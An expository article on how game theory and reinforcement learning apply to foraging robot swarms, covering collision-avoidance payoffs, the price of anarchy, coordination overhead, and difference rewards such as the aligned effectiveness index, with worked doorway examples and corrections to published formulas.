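# Can self-interested learning robots reach the system optimum? Game theory and reinforcement learning in cooperative robot swarms

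## Robot swarms, selfish choice and the system optimum

A robot swarm is a group of robots that work towards a common goal, although each can sense and affect only what is near it. The group has no leader, and any robot can take the place of another. Kaminka (2025), in *Swarms can be rational*, defines a swarm as a group whose members can each interact with only a few others at a time, however large the group grows. Ant colonies, crowds of pedestrians and road traffic have the same limit.

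The robots in a swarm share a goal, but each makes its own decisions. Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for learning, through trial and error, which actions bring a higher numerical reward. Researchers combine the two to ask whether robots that each learn to increase their own reward can end up doing what is best for the whole swarm.

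### The foraging task

Most of this research uses one test task, foraging. Robots search an arena for items, carry them to a nest (also called "home" or "base") and go out again. One robot can carry an item alone, and the swarm's score is the total number of items the robots bring in. *Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems* (2004) calls foraging one of the oldest and most studied problems in robotics. Related practical tasks include harvesting, mine clearance and search and rescue. The most successful commercial one is order picking, in which robots fetch goods from warehouse shelves and bring them to packing stations. *Heterogeneous foraging swarms can be better* (Kaminka and Douchan, 2025) notes that Amazon paid 775 million dollars for Kiva Systems, which built such a system.

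Robots have solid bodies, so they get in each other's way. They crowd where items are dense and especially around the nest, where loaded robots coming in meet empty ones going out. Two or three robots usually collect more items than one, but as the arena fills, each additional robot adds less, and past some density the total falls.

When two robots are about to collide, each needs a routine for getting clear, here called an avoidance method. One of the many existing methods makes the robot reverse for a set time or distance. Another adds random noise to the direction of retreat, and a third steers towards the emptiest space nearby. In a family of methods called "aggression", the robot with the higher aggression value takes the right of way and the other gives way. No method works best everywhere. Kaminka and Douchan report from earlier studies that every method breaks down at some density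 of robots, and that this density differs from method to method. In most of the work on rational swarms, as Kaminka calls his approach, the program for searching and carrying stays fixed, and a robot learns only which avoidance method to use when it is about to collide.

### What a robot can sense, and why central planning is often ruled out

Kaminka and Douchan assume only that a robot can find and transport items, tell the direction of other robots within a short range, and keep time on its own clock, which need not match the other robots' clocks. It can therefore time how long a collision took to resolve and how long it then worked before the next one. It does not know which avoidance method another robot has chosen, how many robots are in the swarm, or how many items reached the nest while it was away.

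Kaminka illustrates the problem with this ignorance using a robot that is leaving the nest and about to collide with one coming home. People waiting for a lift let others out first, and by the same logic the incoming robot should perhaps back off. The right choice depends on whether the incoming robot carries an item, how close it is to dropping that item, and what robots out of sight are doing, but neither robot has this information.

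The robots also have limited hardware. The Krembot, which appears in many of the experiments, is a cylinder 6.5 cm across with 128 KB of memory, and it cannot work out its position in the arena. *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (Shtossel and Kaminka, 2026) lists other common research robots with as little as 2 KB. So little memory leaves no room for a deep neural network, the usual tool of current reinforcement learning.

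A central computer that sees every robot could in principle plan collision-free paths for the whole fleet, and this can be the better choice for a small fleet in a tidy building. Central planning gets harder as the fleet grows, because computing optimal paths for many robots is intractable and the computer needs a reliable link to every robot. *Swarms Can be Rational* (Douchan, Wolf and Kaminka, 2019) points out that letting the robots decide jointly over a network removes the central computer but still requires a lot of communication. Even a perfectly planned fleet needs some onboard collision avoidance, because people walking around a warehouse do not follow planned paths, and robots break down or slow as their batteries drain.

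*Adaptive Multi-Robot Coordination* (Kaminka, Erusalimchik and Kraus, 2010) calls computing an optimal foraging plan a purely theoretical exercise. Items slip from grippers, and a planner would have to predict the time, length and consequences of each of the hundreds of collisions in a typical run. Swarm methods do not guarantee that robots will avoid every collision, but they are simple to install and keep working when robots join or drop out.

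### Self-interest in a machine

A robot's interests come from its designer, who writes a reward function that turns the robot's measurements into a number. Calling the robot "self-interested" means only that its program chooses whatever raises that number. The term applies even to a robot rewarded only for the items that other robots collect.

Paccagnan (2018), in *Distributed control and game design*, distinguishes agents that have their own aims from cooperative machines, whose aims the designer assigns. The designer must take the aims of drivers on a road network or customers of an electricity supplier as given, but for cooperative machines the task is to choose the aims well. Robots owned by different companies belong in the first group, since each company writes its own rewards. Foraging research mostly assumes one designer for the whole swarm.

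The designer of a swarm could give every robot the team's score as its reward, which would make individual and common interest coincide by definition, but the robots would have trouble measuring that score. A forager can count the items at the nest only when it is there, and it has to judge an avoidance method out in the arena, moments after using it. Broadcasting the score would be of limited help, because in a swarm of fifty a robot could hardly tell from the total whether its last turn was a good one. A reward that each robot computes from its own clock avoids both problems.

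There is also a theoretical reason for local rewards. According to *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (2018), agents can have significantly better performance guarantees when their rewards differ from the system's objective than when they all receive the objective itself. That result concerns agents who divide up a set of resources, so it does not carry over directly to robots that collide, but it does show that giving every agent the team's score is not necessarily the safest design.

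A robot with a local reward may raise it in ways that leave other robots worse off. In *A Survey of Collectives*, Tumer and Wolpert treat this as the central problem of a class of systems they call collectives, in which each agent optimises its own performance and a separate criterion measures how well the whole system does.

### Two robots in a doorway

A small numerical example shows the danger. Two robots meet at the entrance to the nest, and each has two avoidance methods, pushing on or backing off. A cycle is the time from one collision to the next. It consists of avoidance time, in which the robot resolves the collision, and working time, in which it forages undisturbed. Suppose every cycle lasts 20 seconds, so each second less a robot spends on avoidance is a second more of work. The numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic easy, but the conflict is the one Kaminka describes at the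 nest.

| First robot | Second robot | Avoidance times (s) | Working times (s) | Total work (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| backs off | backs off | 4, 4 | 16, 16 | 32 |
| pushes | backs off | 2, 12 | 18, 8 | 26 |
| backs off | pushes | 12, 2 | 8, 18 | 26 |
| pushes | pushes | 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 20 |

The system optimum is the joint behaviour that gives the highest payoff summed over all robots. If working time is the payoff, the optimum here is for both robots to back off, which gives 32 seconds of work per cycle.

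Suppose each robot's reward is its own working time. When the second robot backs off, the first spends 4 seconds on avoidance if it also backs off and 2 if it pushes. When the second robot pushes, the first spends 12 seconds if it backs off and 10 if it pushes. Pushing saves the first robot 2 seconds in either case, and the same is true for the second. Both therefore push, and together they work 20 seconds per cycle instead of the 32 they would work if both backed off. Over an hour, their combined working time is 60 minutes instead of 96.

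Both robots pushing is the only Nash equilibrium in this game, meaning the only joint choice from which neither robot gains by changing its own action alone. Both backing off is not an equilibrium, because either robot could save 2 seconds by switching to pushing. As the table shows, the problem is that a push saves the pusher 2 seconds but delays the other robot by 8, and the pusher's reward does not include that delay.

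This happens even if the robots don't know the table. A robot that only times its own collisions will find that pushing takes 2 seconds less on average, however often the other robot pushes, so accurate learning leads it to the bad outcome. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, although both would do better if both kept silent. Kaminka's group at Bar Ilan University makes the same comparison in its online overview, *Rational Swarms*.

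The price of anarchy measures such a loss as the ratio of the worst Nash equilibrium to the system optimum. In the doorway it is 32/20, or 1.6. A value of 1 would mean that every equilibrium is optimal. Some papers invert the ratio. *Tractable mechanisms for computing near-optimal utility functions* (2021) divides the performance at equilibrium by the best achievable, which would make the doorway's value 0.625. Kaminka uses the phrase more loosely, for any case in which robots lower the collective payoff by maximising local rewards.

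The loss depends on the times in the table as well as on the selfish reward. Suppose that two pushing robots jammed for 14 seconds each instead of 10. A robot facing a pusher would then do better to back off, at 12 seconds. If each robot sticks to one action, the game now has two stable outcomes, in which one robot pushes and the other gives way. The total in each is 26 seconds, still short of 32. Each outcome favours a different robot, and the table does not determine which one a pair of learners will reach.

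### From the doorway to a swarm

Kaminka's group at Bar Ilan University in Israel has worked on this problem since before 2010. In 2010, Kaminka and colleagues gave each robot a reward based on the share of each cycle that it loses to avoidance. As in the doorway example, this reward ignores the delay a robot causes to others, so in 2019 Douchan and colleagues added an estimate of that delay so that each robot's reward would agree with the team's. Kaminka's 2025 article combines fifteen years of this work in one model, and Shtossel and Kaminka have since adapted the learning to robots with very little memory.

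Whether such a swarm reaches its system optimum depends on several separate questions. The first is whether the optimum is an equilibrium. This depends only on the payoffs and can be checked by hand; in the doorway example, it is not. A designer can make the optimum an equilibrium by changing the reward, but other, worse equilibria may remain, which is why the price of anarchy is calculated from the worst equilibrium.

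Even if the system optimum is an equilibrium, learning robots may not reach it. Each robot sees its own actions and rewards, and those rewards change as the other robots learn. Kaminka and Douchan cite an older result by Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier, who found that simple learners can settle on an inferior equilibrium even when they all receive the same payoff. How fast the agents learned and how often they explored could affect which equilibrium they reached. In 2010 Kaminka and colleagues conjectured that their robots would reach the equilibrium with the highest payoff. Fifteen years later Kaminka still knew of no proof and described convergence as perhaps the most urgent open question in the field, although the swarms had done well in many experiments.

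The doorway example assumes that both robots enter the collision at the same moment, that both notice it, and that a given pair of actions always takes the same time. In a real arena, several collisions go on at once in different places. A robot with poor sensors may not notice that another has hit it from behind, and the same avoidance method can take 3 seconds one time and 8 the next. A theorem about the payoff table may therefore not hold for real robots, and a swarm may also do well where no theorem applies. A high item count does not prove that a swarm has reached its optimum. Experimenters can compare learning robots with robots that always use one avoidance method, but to measure the distance to the optimum they would need to know the optimum, which Kaminka and colleagues considered infeasible to compute for foraging in continuous space.

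## Writing the task as a game with payoffs a robot can measure

The doorway example covers one collision between two robots. A foraging run contains hundreds, and how the robots resolve one affects when and where the next happens. To apply game theory to a whole run, a designer has to specify the players, the choices open to each and the payoff from every sequence of choices, and express that payoff in terms of something a robot can measure.

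### The game tree

Douchan and colleagues begin with an extensive-form game, a tree that contains every possible course of a run. The players are the n robots, and their actions are the avoidance methods. The first n layers of the tree represent the first collision, with one layer for each robot. Each node in a robot's layer has one branch for each method that robot could choose. The next n layers represent the second collision in the same way, and the pattern repeats until the time for the task runs out.

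The robots choose at about the same time, and the game tree puts their choices in ordered layers only because a tree needs an order. A robot in a lower layer does not know what the robots above it chose. Each leaf, where a path ends, holds each robot's payoff for the entire run. These payoffs add up to the swarm's total, which in foraging is the number of items the robots collected.

The leaves lie at different depths because the methods take different amounts of time. Suppose two robots have 60 seconds, and a cycle lasts 20 seconds if both push and 30 if both back off. If they always push, they collide three times and the path runs through six layers, but if they always back off, they collide twice and the path ends after four.

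The tree grows very fast with the number of collisions and robots. Two robots with two methods each have four joint actions (combinations of one method per robot) in every collision, so after ten collisions there are 4^10, or 1,048,576, paths. Twenty robots with the same two methods have that many joint actions in a single collision. Neither the robots nor their designers could fill in the leaves anyway, because they can't predict future collisions. The tree is still useful for proofs because it defines "the best possible run" exactly.

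Douchan and colleagues call the model a "differential" extensive-form game in their abstract and introduction, and they call the swarm's coordination overhead a "differential function". They don't define the word in either phrase, and their model contains no differential equations. Differential games, in which players control positions and speeds that change continuously, are a separate branch of game theory. Kaminka and Douchan, in their fuller version of the model, call it an extensive-form fully cooperative game, which describes it better.

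### Folding the tree into one table

A robot about to collide needs to know the payoff of its choice in that collision, but the tree gives payoffs only for whole runs. Douchan and colleagues therefore divide the swarm's total payoff, U, among individual collisions. A robot's payoff in each collision is its gain minus its cost, and U is the sum of these payoffs over all robots and all collisions. This requires only that payoffs can be added together, as counts of items brought to a nest can.

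Each collision now has its own payoff table, like the one for the doorway. Each cell gives the robots' combined payoff between this collision and the next if they choose the joint action for that cell. Douchan and colleagues call this table the folded game matrix.

The folding has not yet made the problem smaller. The payoff of a joint action in the tenth collision may depend on everything the robots did in the first nine, so every possible history needs its own table. For two robots with two methods each, that means 4^9 = 262,144 tables for the tenth collision alone.

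The next step is to ignore the history of earlier collisions. Douchan and colleagues assume that the result of a collision depends only on the joint action the robots choose in it. Every collision then has the same table, so four cells replace the tree with a million paths, and the run becomes a repeated game, in which the same players play the same game again and again. No robot knows how many collisions a run will contain, so the analysis treats the game as if it never ended. According to *Evolution of the Rational Swarm Model*, the group's online history of its research, this repeated game of unknown length came out of Yinon Douchan's thesis work.

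The argument for this assumption is that, unless the robots learn, having avoided past collisions well does not help a robot avoid the present one. That is reasonable for the manoeuvre itself, but the history also determines where the robots are and what they are doing. Hartman (2022), in *Swarming Bandits*, a master's thesis from Kaminka's group, gives an example in which the same joint action produces two different results. Two robots collide, and one turns left and the other right, each for two seconds. If both were heading for the nest, they correct their course and collide again after two seconds of work, so each has lost half the cycle. If both were searching for items, they carry on in their new directions, and the next collision comes later. Payoffs can also change during a run, because robots tend to collect the nearest items first, which makes later trips longer.

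### Replacing items with seconds

The cells of the table still count items. A robot can measure only its own avoidance time A and working time P, and Douchan and colleagues connect these to the payoff with three further assumptions. A robot gains nothing while it is resolving a collision. While it is working, it gains a fixed amount g per second. For every second it operates, whether avoiding or working, it pays a fixed cost c, for example in battery charge. Its payoff for one cycle is then

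g × P − c × (A + P).

The papers write alpha and beta for these two rates and swap the letters between 2019 and 2025, so g and c are safer.

The coordination overhead, CO, is the avoidance time summed over all robots, divided by the duration T of the run. It ranges from 0, when no robot ever has to avoid another, to n, when all n robots spend the entire run avoiding each other.

The link between overhead and payoff follows from adding up the robots' time. A robot is either avoiding or working in every second of the run, so n robots have n × T seconds between them. Avoidance uses up T × CO of these seconds and leaves T × (n − CO) for work. The total payoff is therefore

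U = g × T × (n − CO) − c × n × T.

The payoff falls linearly as the overhead rises. The cost term doesn't depend on what the robots choose, because every robot runs for T seconds. Minimising the overhead is therefore the same as maximising the payoff, and the overhead consists entirely of times that robots can measure.

In the doorway example, a run of 40 seconds covers two cycles. If the robots both push in one cycle and both back off in the other, they spend a combined 20 + 8 = 28 seconds on avoidance, so the overhead is 28/40 = 0.7. They work for the remaining 52 of their 80 combined seconds of operation. With g = 1 and c = 0.1, their total payoff is 52 − 0.1 × 80 = 44.

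| Behaviour over 40 seconds | Overhead | Working time of both robots (s) | Payoff | Payoff by the published formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both back off twice | 0.4 | 64 | 56 | 16 |
| both push once, both back off once | 0.7 | 52 | 44 | 4 |
| both push twice | 1.0 | 40 | 32 | −8 |

The last column differs because the published formula contains an error. In both the 2019 and the 2025 paper, the proof replaces the robots' summed working time, divided by T, with 1 − CO, when it should be n − CO. Hartman's thesis supports the correction by proving that working time and avoidance time, each summed over the robots and divided by the duration, add up to n. The published formula gives a payoff that is too low by g × T × (n − 1), which is 40 in the doorway. The error is the same for every run of a given length, so the ranking of the runs does not change and the theorem's conclusion stands. However,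 the formula would mislead a designer who used it to predict whether a swarm's payoff would be positive, because in the doorway it gives −8 instead of 32.

The overhead formula holds as long as each robot's time divides into avoidance and work and every robot has the same g. It doesn't require the single table or the assumption that history is irrelevant, and robots can collide in different places at different times. If one robot had a higher g than another, each second it spent on avoidance would reduce the swarm's payoff more, and the total overhead would no longer rank the runs correctly.

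### Why the best run repeats one joint action

A robot can't decide what to do in its next collision just from knowing that overhead should be low. Douchan and colleagues connect that goal to the robot's choice with the effectiveness index (EI), the 2010 reward of Kaminka and colleagues. EI is the share of a cycle that a robot loses to avoidance, A / (A + P), so a lower value is better despite the name.

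Adding up all robots' EIs gives one number for each joint action. In the doorway, this sum is 0.4 if both robots back off, 0.7 if one pushes and the other backs off, and 1.0 if both push. The second theorem states that the overhead of a run is at least the smallest of these sums, whatever joint actions the robots choose.

The proof assumes that all robots enter every collision together, so that a cycle has the same length l for all of them. The robots' total avoidance time in a cycle is then l times the summed EI of the joint action they chose. Adding up the cycles and dividing by T gives

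CO = (l₁/T) × E₁ + (l₂/T) × E₂ + …,

where E₁ is the summed EI in the first cycle, and so on. The fractions l/T add up to 1, so the overhead is a weighted average of the summed EIs, and an average cannot be smaller than its smallest member. For the robots that push in one cycle and back off in the next, it is half of 1.0 plus half of 0.4, or 0.7, as before. They reach 0.4 only by backing off every time.

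The system optimum of the whole run is therefore the best joint action for one collision, repeated until the end. A run rarely stops exactly at the end of a cycle, but after hundreds of collisions one unfinished cycle hardly matters. Under these assumptions the swarm gains nothing by taking turns, or by accepting a bad result now to get a better one later.

The robots still cannot identify the best joint action, because each measures only its own EI, and a push in the doorway lowers the pusher's EI while raising the sum of all the robots' EIs.

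### Averaging over time

In a real arena, cycles differ in length, so it matters how a robot or a designer averages the results. Hartman compares two swarms that both work for nine minutes after each collision. One needs one minute to resolve a collision and the other needs five. The swarms are equally good when measured by working time per collision, but in half an hour each robot in the first works for 27 minutes and each robot in the second for 18.

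Averaging over collisions can even reverse a ranking, because it doesn't account for how many cycles fit into an hour. Suppose a third method needed eight minutes and then gave twelve minutes of undisturbed work. It would have the highest working time per collision of the three, but a robot using it would work for 36 minutes in an hour, while a robot using the one-minute method would work for 54.

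The EI has the same problem. Suppose a robot spends two seconds on avoidance in a four-second cycle and then two seconds in a forty-second cycle. Its EIs are 0.5 and 0.05, which average 0.275, but it has lost only 4 of 44 seconds, or 9 per cent. The weights l/T in the overhead theorem correct this. For real robots, Douchan and colleagues suggest averaging the avoidance and working times before dividing, which also gives the correct share.

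Kaminka warns in his 2025 article that dividing the total payoff by the number of conflicts is tempting but incorrect, and he divides by elapsed time instead. But the general formula for the collective reward in Shtossel and Kaminka's 2026 paper divides by the number of collisions. Taken literally, the formula ranks strategies correctly only if they all have the same average cycle length.

### Collision types as states

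With a single payoff table, a robot has to treat every collision alike. But speeding up may be a good response to being hit from behind, while it would be a poor response to a head-on collision. Kaminka's 2025 version of the model allows for such differences by treating the task as a Markov team game, in which play moves between several payoff tables and all players receive the same payoff.

The game consists of the robots, a set of collision types called states, the joint actions, transition probabilities and a team payoff. When robots enter a collision, each one chooses a method according to its strategy, a rule that assigns a method to each collision type. Their joint action resolves the collision, and they work until the next one. The probability that the next collision is of a given type depends on the current type and the joint action. If there is only one type, the model reduces to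 the repeated game described above.

Kaminka ranks strategies by their average payoff because, over an endless run, the total would grow without limit for any strategy with a positive payoff and could not be used to compare them. His payoff for a single cycle subtracts a loss only for avoidance time, but it has the same form as the 2019 version. Douchan and colleagues' payoff can be rearranged as (g − c) × P − c × A, a net gain for each second of work and a loss for each second of avoidance. Kaminka also lets the two rates differ from robot to robot.

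If every robot received the team payoff, the system optimum would be a Nash equilibrium. Hartman proves this by contradiction. If one robot could raise its payoff by changing only its own strategy, it would also raise the team payoff, so the original joint strategy could not have been optimal.

The equilibrium that self-interested robots reach in this game does not always maximise the collective payoff, although Kaminka writes that it does. Hartman's proof does not show this either. Suppose two robots meet head-on and each receives the sum of their working times. If both swerve right they get 32 seconds, if both swerve left they get 30, and if they swerve to opposite sides and block each other again they get 10. Both swerving left is an equilibrium, because a robot that switched alone would cut the payoff from 30 to 10, but it is not the optimum. In a real swarm the robots do not even receive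 the team payoff. The model defines the best strategy but not how the robots could find it.

The transition probabilities are the important addition, because they bring back the effect of one collision on the next. Hartman constructs a game of 100 seconds in which every cycle lasts ten seconds. There are two types of collision, easy and hard, and two joint actions:

| Joint action | Work after an easy collision (s) | Work after a hard collision (s) | Next collision |
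|---|---|---|---|
| first | 9 | 0 | always easy |
| second | 8 | 1 | always hard |

A swarm that chooses the better joint action for each type of collision takes the first action in easy collisions and the second in hard ones. If the run starts with a hard collision, the swarm gets one second of work, meets another hard collision, and repeats this until the run ends, working for 10 seconds out of 100. A swarm that always takes the first joint action gets no work from the first cycle and nine seconds from each of the other nine, a total of 81 seconds.

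Here robots do better by accepting a bad result now for a better one later. The theorem on overhead excludes this case because it holds only where the robots' choices do not affect which collisions they meet next. Hartman's learning method does not solve the problem either, because it assumes that every type of collision is equally likely to come next, whatever the robots do. Kaminka's model drops that assumption, but the robots do not know the transition probabilities.

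A designer must also decide how finely to distinguish the types. Kaminka's group has used the side on which the collision happens, the robot's position in the arena and the number of robots nearby. Such rough labels can group situations that call for different responses. Shtossel and Kaminka show two situations with the same number of neighbours in mirrored positions, where a move that is safe in one is dangerous in the other. Finer labels soon need more memory than a small robot has. If a robot sits at the centre of a five-by-five grid and records only whether each of the other 24 squares is occupied, there are 2^24, or 16,777,216, possible states. Storing one byte for each would take 128 times the memory of a Krembot.

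### Which assumptions fail in a real swarm

Douchan and colleagues list seven assumptions with a reason for each, and Kaminka and Douchan (2025) repeat most of them. The following table includes these assumptions, and its first two rows add two more that the model needs.

| Assumption | Where the model uses it | In a real swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Robots coordinate only to get out of each other's way | everywhere | true of foraging with light items; false if two robots must lift one item together |
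| The swarm's payoff is the sum of the robots' payoffs | everywhere | true of collected items |
| A robot gains nothing during avoidance | overhead formula | roughly true, though avoidance can move a robot towards or away from its goal |
| Gain is proportional to working time | overhead formula | false if the search program is poor or items run out |
| Cost is proportional to operating time | overhead formula | false if some methods use more energy |
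| The result depends only on the present joint action | single table, overhead theorem | false in general |
| All robots have the same cycle length for a joint action | overhead theorem | false in all but the smallest groups |
| An absent robot contributes nothing | rewards that compare the swarm with and without a robot | true by definition |
| Removing one robot leaves the cycle length unchanged | the same rewards, in the 2019 version | plausible in a large swarm, doubtful in a small one |

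The least realistic assumption is that all robots share each cycle. Kaminka writes that there is "no reason, and no possibility" that all robots collide together. Robots blocking each other at the nest don't share a cycle with robots tangled up at the far wall, and no single joint action describes what both groups are doing.

Kaminka describes a mathematical fix from Douchan's thesis, which treats a robot not involved in a collision as having chosen a special action with no avoidance time and a full cycle of work. In the mathematical model, every robot then takes part in every collision. The robots cannot use this fix, because a robot at the nest cannot know that a collision at the far wall has just started a new cycle. Kaminka leaves a proper treatment of such scattered collisions to future work, as Douchan and colleagues did six years earlier.

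Sometimes only one of the two robots in a collision notices it. Kaminka and Douchan expect this to do little harm. The robot that did not notice carries on with its task and learns nothing, while the other learns from its own measurements as usual. A robot may also run into a second collision while it is still resolving the first. It then breaks off the first manoeuvre, counts the whole cycle up to that point as avoidance time and chooses a method again. With these rules, each robot can still keep its records when the assumption fails, but the theorem does not extend to such a swarm, so its guarantee that repeating one joint action is optimal no longer applies.

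Varying times are easier to deal with. Two robots that meet in a corridor will collide more often than two that meet in an open space, even if they use the same methods, so the cells of the table can hold averages. If these averages do not change during the run, the summed EI of a joint action is its average total avoidance time divided by its average cycle length, and the argument about weighted averages still holds over a long run.

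### When time is a bad stand-in for items

The formula treats g as a constant, so a second of work is worth the same whatever the robot does with it. In the group's experiments, rewards based on time did at least as well as rewards based on items, but Kaminka reports that robots sometimes learned to move about "doing essentially nothing". This happened when the underlying program for searching and carrying was ineffective, so g was close to zero.

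Hartman describes one such case. In a simulated arena, red lights marked the food and blue lights marked the nest. The robots moved around, avoiding walls and each other, until they detected the light they were looking for, which was possible only at short range, and then headed towards it. Most collisions happen near the food and the nest, so the robots learned to stay away from both. They moved in a circle at a fixed distance from each other and avoided collisions entirely.

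These robots scored perfectly on the measure they were learning from, because all their time counted as working time. Two such robots in the 40-second example would have an overhead of 0, and the formula would give them a payoff of 72, the highest possible, even though they had collected nothing and spent 8 on running costs. The learning did what the designer had asked for, and the fault was in the search program. A designer should check that undisturbed robots bring in items before rewarding them for being undisturbed.

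Time can also be a misleading measure when the program is sound, because an avoidance method determines where a robot resumes work as well as how long the collision takes. In Hartman's example, a robot that reverses for two seconds loses as much time as one that stops for two seconds, but ends up further from its goal. Hartman also ran simulations in which all robots always used the same method, with 50 runs for each setting. Reversing for one second gave almost the same working time as turning towards the emptiest direction for one second, but a very different number of items. Among versions of the same method that differed only in duration, the number of items rose linearly with working time. Hartman therefore let the robots in the main experiments choose only between versions of a single method, which keeps the time measure reliable but leaves the swarm fewer ways to improve.

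Energy use causes a similar difficulty. Two methods may take equally long while one drains the battery faster, and a robot that measures only time cannot tell them apart. Kaminka suggests giving each method its own cost rate, but leaves this for future research. The measurements can also be wrong. Some real robots have trouble telling a wall from another robot, and Kaminka considers the distinction critical because only a collision with another robot should start a new cycle. A robot that mistakes walls for robots will record avoidance time and start new cycles when there was no other robot to avoid.

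## Giving each robot a reward that agrees with the team's

A robot can compute the effectiveness index (EI) from its own clock. In 2010, Kaminka and colleagues conjectured that robots that lower their own EI also raise the swarm's payoff. Kaminka and Douchan now call that conjecture generally incorrect. When the researchers moved from foraging to order picking, robots that learned from EI did not reliably do well.

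### Why the effectiveness index fails in the doorway

In the doorway example every cycle lasts 20 seconds, so each robot's EI is its avoidance time divided by 20.

| First robot | Second robot | First robot's EI | Second robot's EI | Summed EI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| backs off | backs off | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| pushes | backs off | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| backs off | pushes | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| pushes | pushes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

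As with working time, each robot does better by pushing, whatever the other does. Pushing lowers a robot's EI by 0.1 and raises the other robot's by 0.4. Two robots that learn from EI therefore end up in the bottom row, which has the highest coordination overhead.

EI fails when a method delays other robots by more than it saves the robot that uses it. If a push delayed the other robot by only 1 second instead of 8, the pair would gain a second from each push, and EI would favour the right method. To fix this, a designer has to include the delay to other robots in the reward.

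### Potential games

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley published the standard account of potential games in 1996. A game is a potential game if there is a single function Φ of the joint action, the potential, that tracks every player's incentives. Whenever one player changes its action and the others keep theirs, the change in that player's reward equals the change in Φ:

rᵢ(new action, others) − rᵢ(old action, others) = Φ(new action, others) − Φ(old action, others).

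When the number of joint actions is finite, the joint action with the highest potential Φ is a Nash equilibrium, by the same argument that Hartman used for a shared team payoff. If players take turns switching to better actions, they must eventually stop, because each switch raises Φ, which can take only finitely many values. They stop at a joint action from which no single player can raise Φ. This may be only a local optimum, where two players could still raise Φ by switching together.

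Selfish robots can reach a bad outcome for the team even in a potential game, and the doorway with selfish rewards is an example. Each robot gains 2 seconds by pushing, whatever the other does, so "2 times the number of pushing robots" is a potential. It is highest when both push, which is the worst outcome for the pair. The doorway is therefore a counterexample to the claim in Kaminka's 2025 article that self-interested choices in a potential game necessarily lead to an equilibrium that also maximises the rewards of others. The designer needs a game whose potential is the team's payoff.

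### The difference reward

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer supplied a recipe for such games in the late 1990s. Their *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls a reward "factored" if the whole system benefits whenever the reward increases, which is what "aligned" means here. The reward they proposed is the wonderful life utility, named after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. Later papers call it the difference reward. If G is the team's payoff, robot i receives

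Dᵢ = G(its action, others) − G(robot i absent, others).

When robot i switches actions and the others keep theirs, the second term of Dᵢ does not change, because it describes a world without robot i. The change in Dᵢ therefore equals the change in G, so the game is by definition a potential game with potential G.

The proof holds for any second term that does not depend on robot i's own action, whether or not that term represents the robot's absence. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* states the result in this general form and adds that the wonderful life utility is factored for any fixed action used to represent absence. Setting the second term to zero gives every robot the team's payoff, the simplest aligned reward.

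In the doorway, the team's payoff G is the pair's total working time. A robot alone at the doorway works for all 20 seconds, so G without robot i is 20.

| The robot | The other robot | Total work (s) | Difference reward (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| backs off | backs off | 32 | 12 |
| pushes | backs off | 26 | 6 |
| backs off | pushes | 26 | 6 |
| pushes | pushes | 20 | 0 |

Backing off now scores 6 seconds better than pushing, whether the other robot backs off (12 against 6) or pushes (6 against 0), because a push delays the other robot by 8 seconds and saves the pusher only 2. The only equilibrium is for both robots to back off, and the price of anarchy falls from 1.6 to 1. The reward also works in the variant where two pushing robots jam for 14 seconds each, because every push lowers the total there too.

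The difference reward has the same equilibria as the team's payoff alone, but it is easier to learn from. Suppose there are 25 separate doorways with a pair of robots at each, all choosing at random. If each robot receives the total working time of all 50 robots, its own choice changes that total by 6 seconds, while the other 24 pairs make it vary from cycle to cycle with a standard deviation of about 21 seconds. The difference reward removes the other pairs' contribution, because they work just as long whether or not this robot exists. It leaves only the robot's own effect and the variation its partner causes.

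Wolpert and Tumer call this property learnability. Roughly, it measures how much a reward depends on the robot's own move compared with everyone else's. According to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, the wonderful life utility usually has far better learnability than a shared team payoff, and a related reward, the aristocrat utility, does better still. The aristocrat utility takes the team's payoff and subtracts its average over all the actions the robot could have taken. If that average weights the actions equally, a doorway robot receives +3 for backing off and −3 for pushing, whatever its partner does. Calculating this reward requires working out the team's payoff for every action the robot did not take.

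### The aligned effectiveness index

The difference reward requires a team payoff G. In 2019, Douchan and colleagues used the summed EI of all robots as G because the overhead theorem ties that sum to the swarm's payoff. Kaminka and Douchan call the resulting reward the aligned effectiveness index (AEI). It is the summed EI with robot i in the collision minus the summed EI without it, and each robot tries to minimize it.

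Let l be the length of the cycle and l′ the length it would have had without robot i. Written out, the index has four parts:

AEIᵢ = Aᵢ/l + (sum of the others' A)/l − (sum of the others' A without i)/l′ − (robot i's own EI when absent).

The first part is the old EI. The next two give the change that robot i causes in the others' lost time. The last is an oddity of the definition. An absent robot has no EI, so the designer has to choose a number to use instead.

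Kaminka and Douchan consider two answers. If the absent robot is simply gone, its EI is 0, and the cycle without it is at most as long as the real one. If it is present but useless, stuck in avoidance for the whole cycle, its EI is 1 and the cycle length stays the same. Let H be the extra avoidance time that robot i causes, meaning the others' avoidance time with it minus their avoidance time without it. The two answers then give an upper and a lower bound:

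EIᵢ + H/l′ ≥ AEIᵢ ≥ EIᵢ + H/l − 1.

The proof derives the two bounds from different assumptions about a robot's absence, so they do not always enclose the same quantity. Suppose that removing a robot would shorten the cycle from 20 seconds to 10, and that four other robots would each still spend 8 of those 10 seconds on avoidance. The calculation with the robot removed subtracts 32/10 = 3.2 for those four. The lower bound subtracts 32/20 + 1 = 2.6, so the true value lies 0.6 below it. If removing one robot leaves the cycle length unchanged, the bounds differ by exactly 1 for every action, and this constant does not affect which action is best. Kaminka and Douchan conjecture that the cycle lengths with and without the robot converge as the swarm grows, but they have no proof.

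With l′ replaced by l and the constant dropped, the index becomes

AEIᵢ = (Aᵢ + H) / (Aᵢ + Pᵢ).

In the doorway, a robot with no opponent loses no time, so H is the other robot's avoidance time. If both robots back off, each gets (4 + 4)/20 = 0.4. If one pushes, each gets (2 + 12)/20 = 0.7, and if both push, each gets 1.0. These are the summed EIs from the first table, so each robot now receives the number the swarm should minimise.

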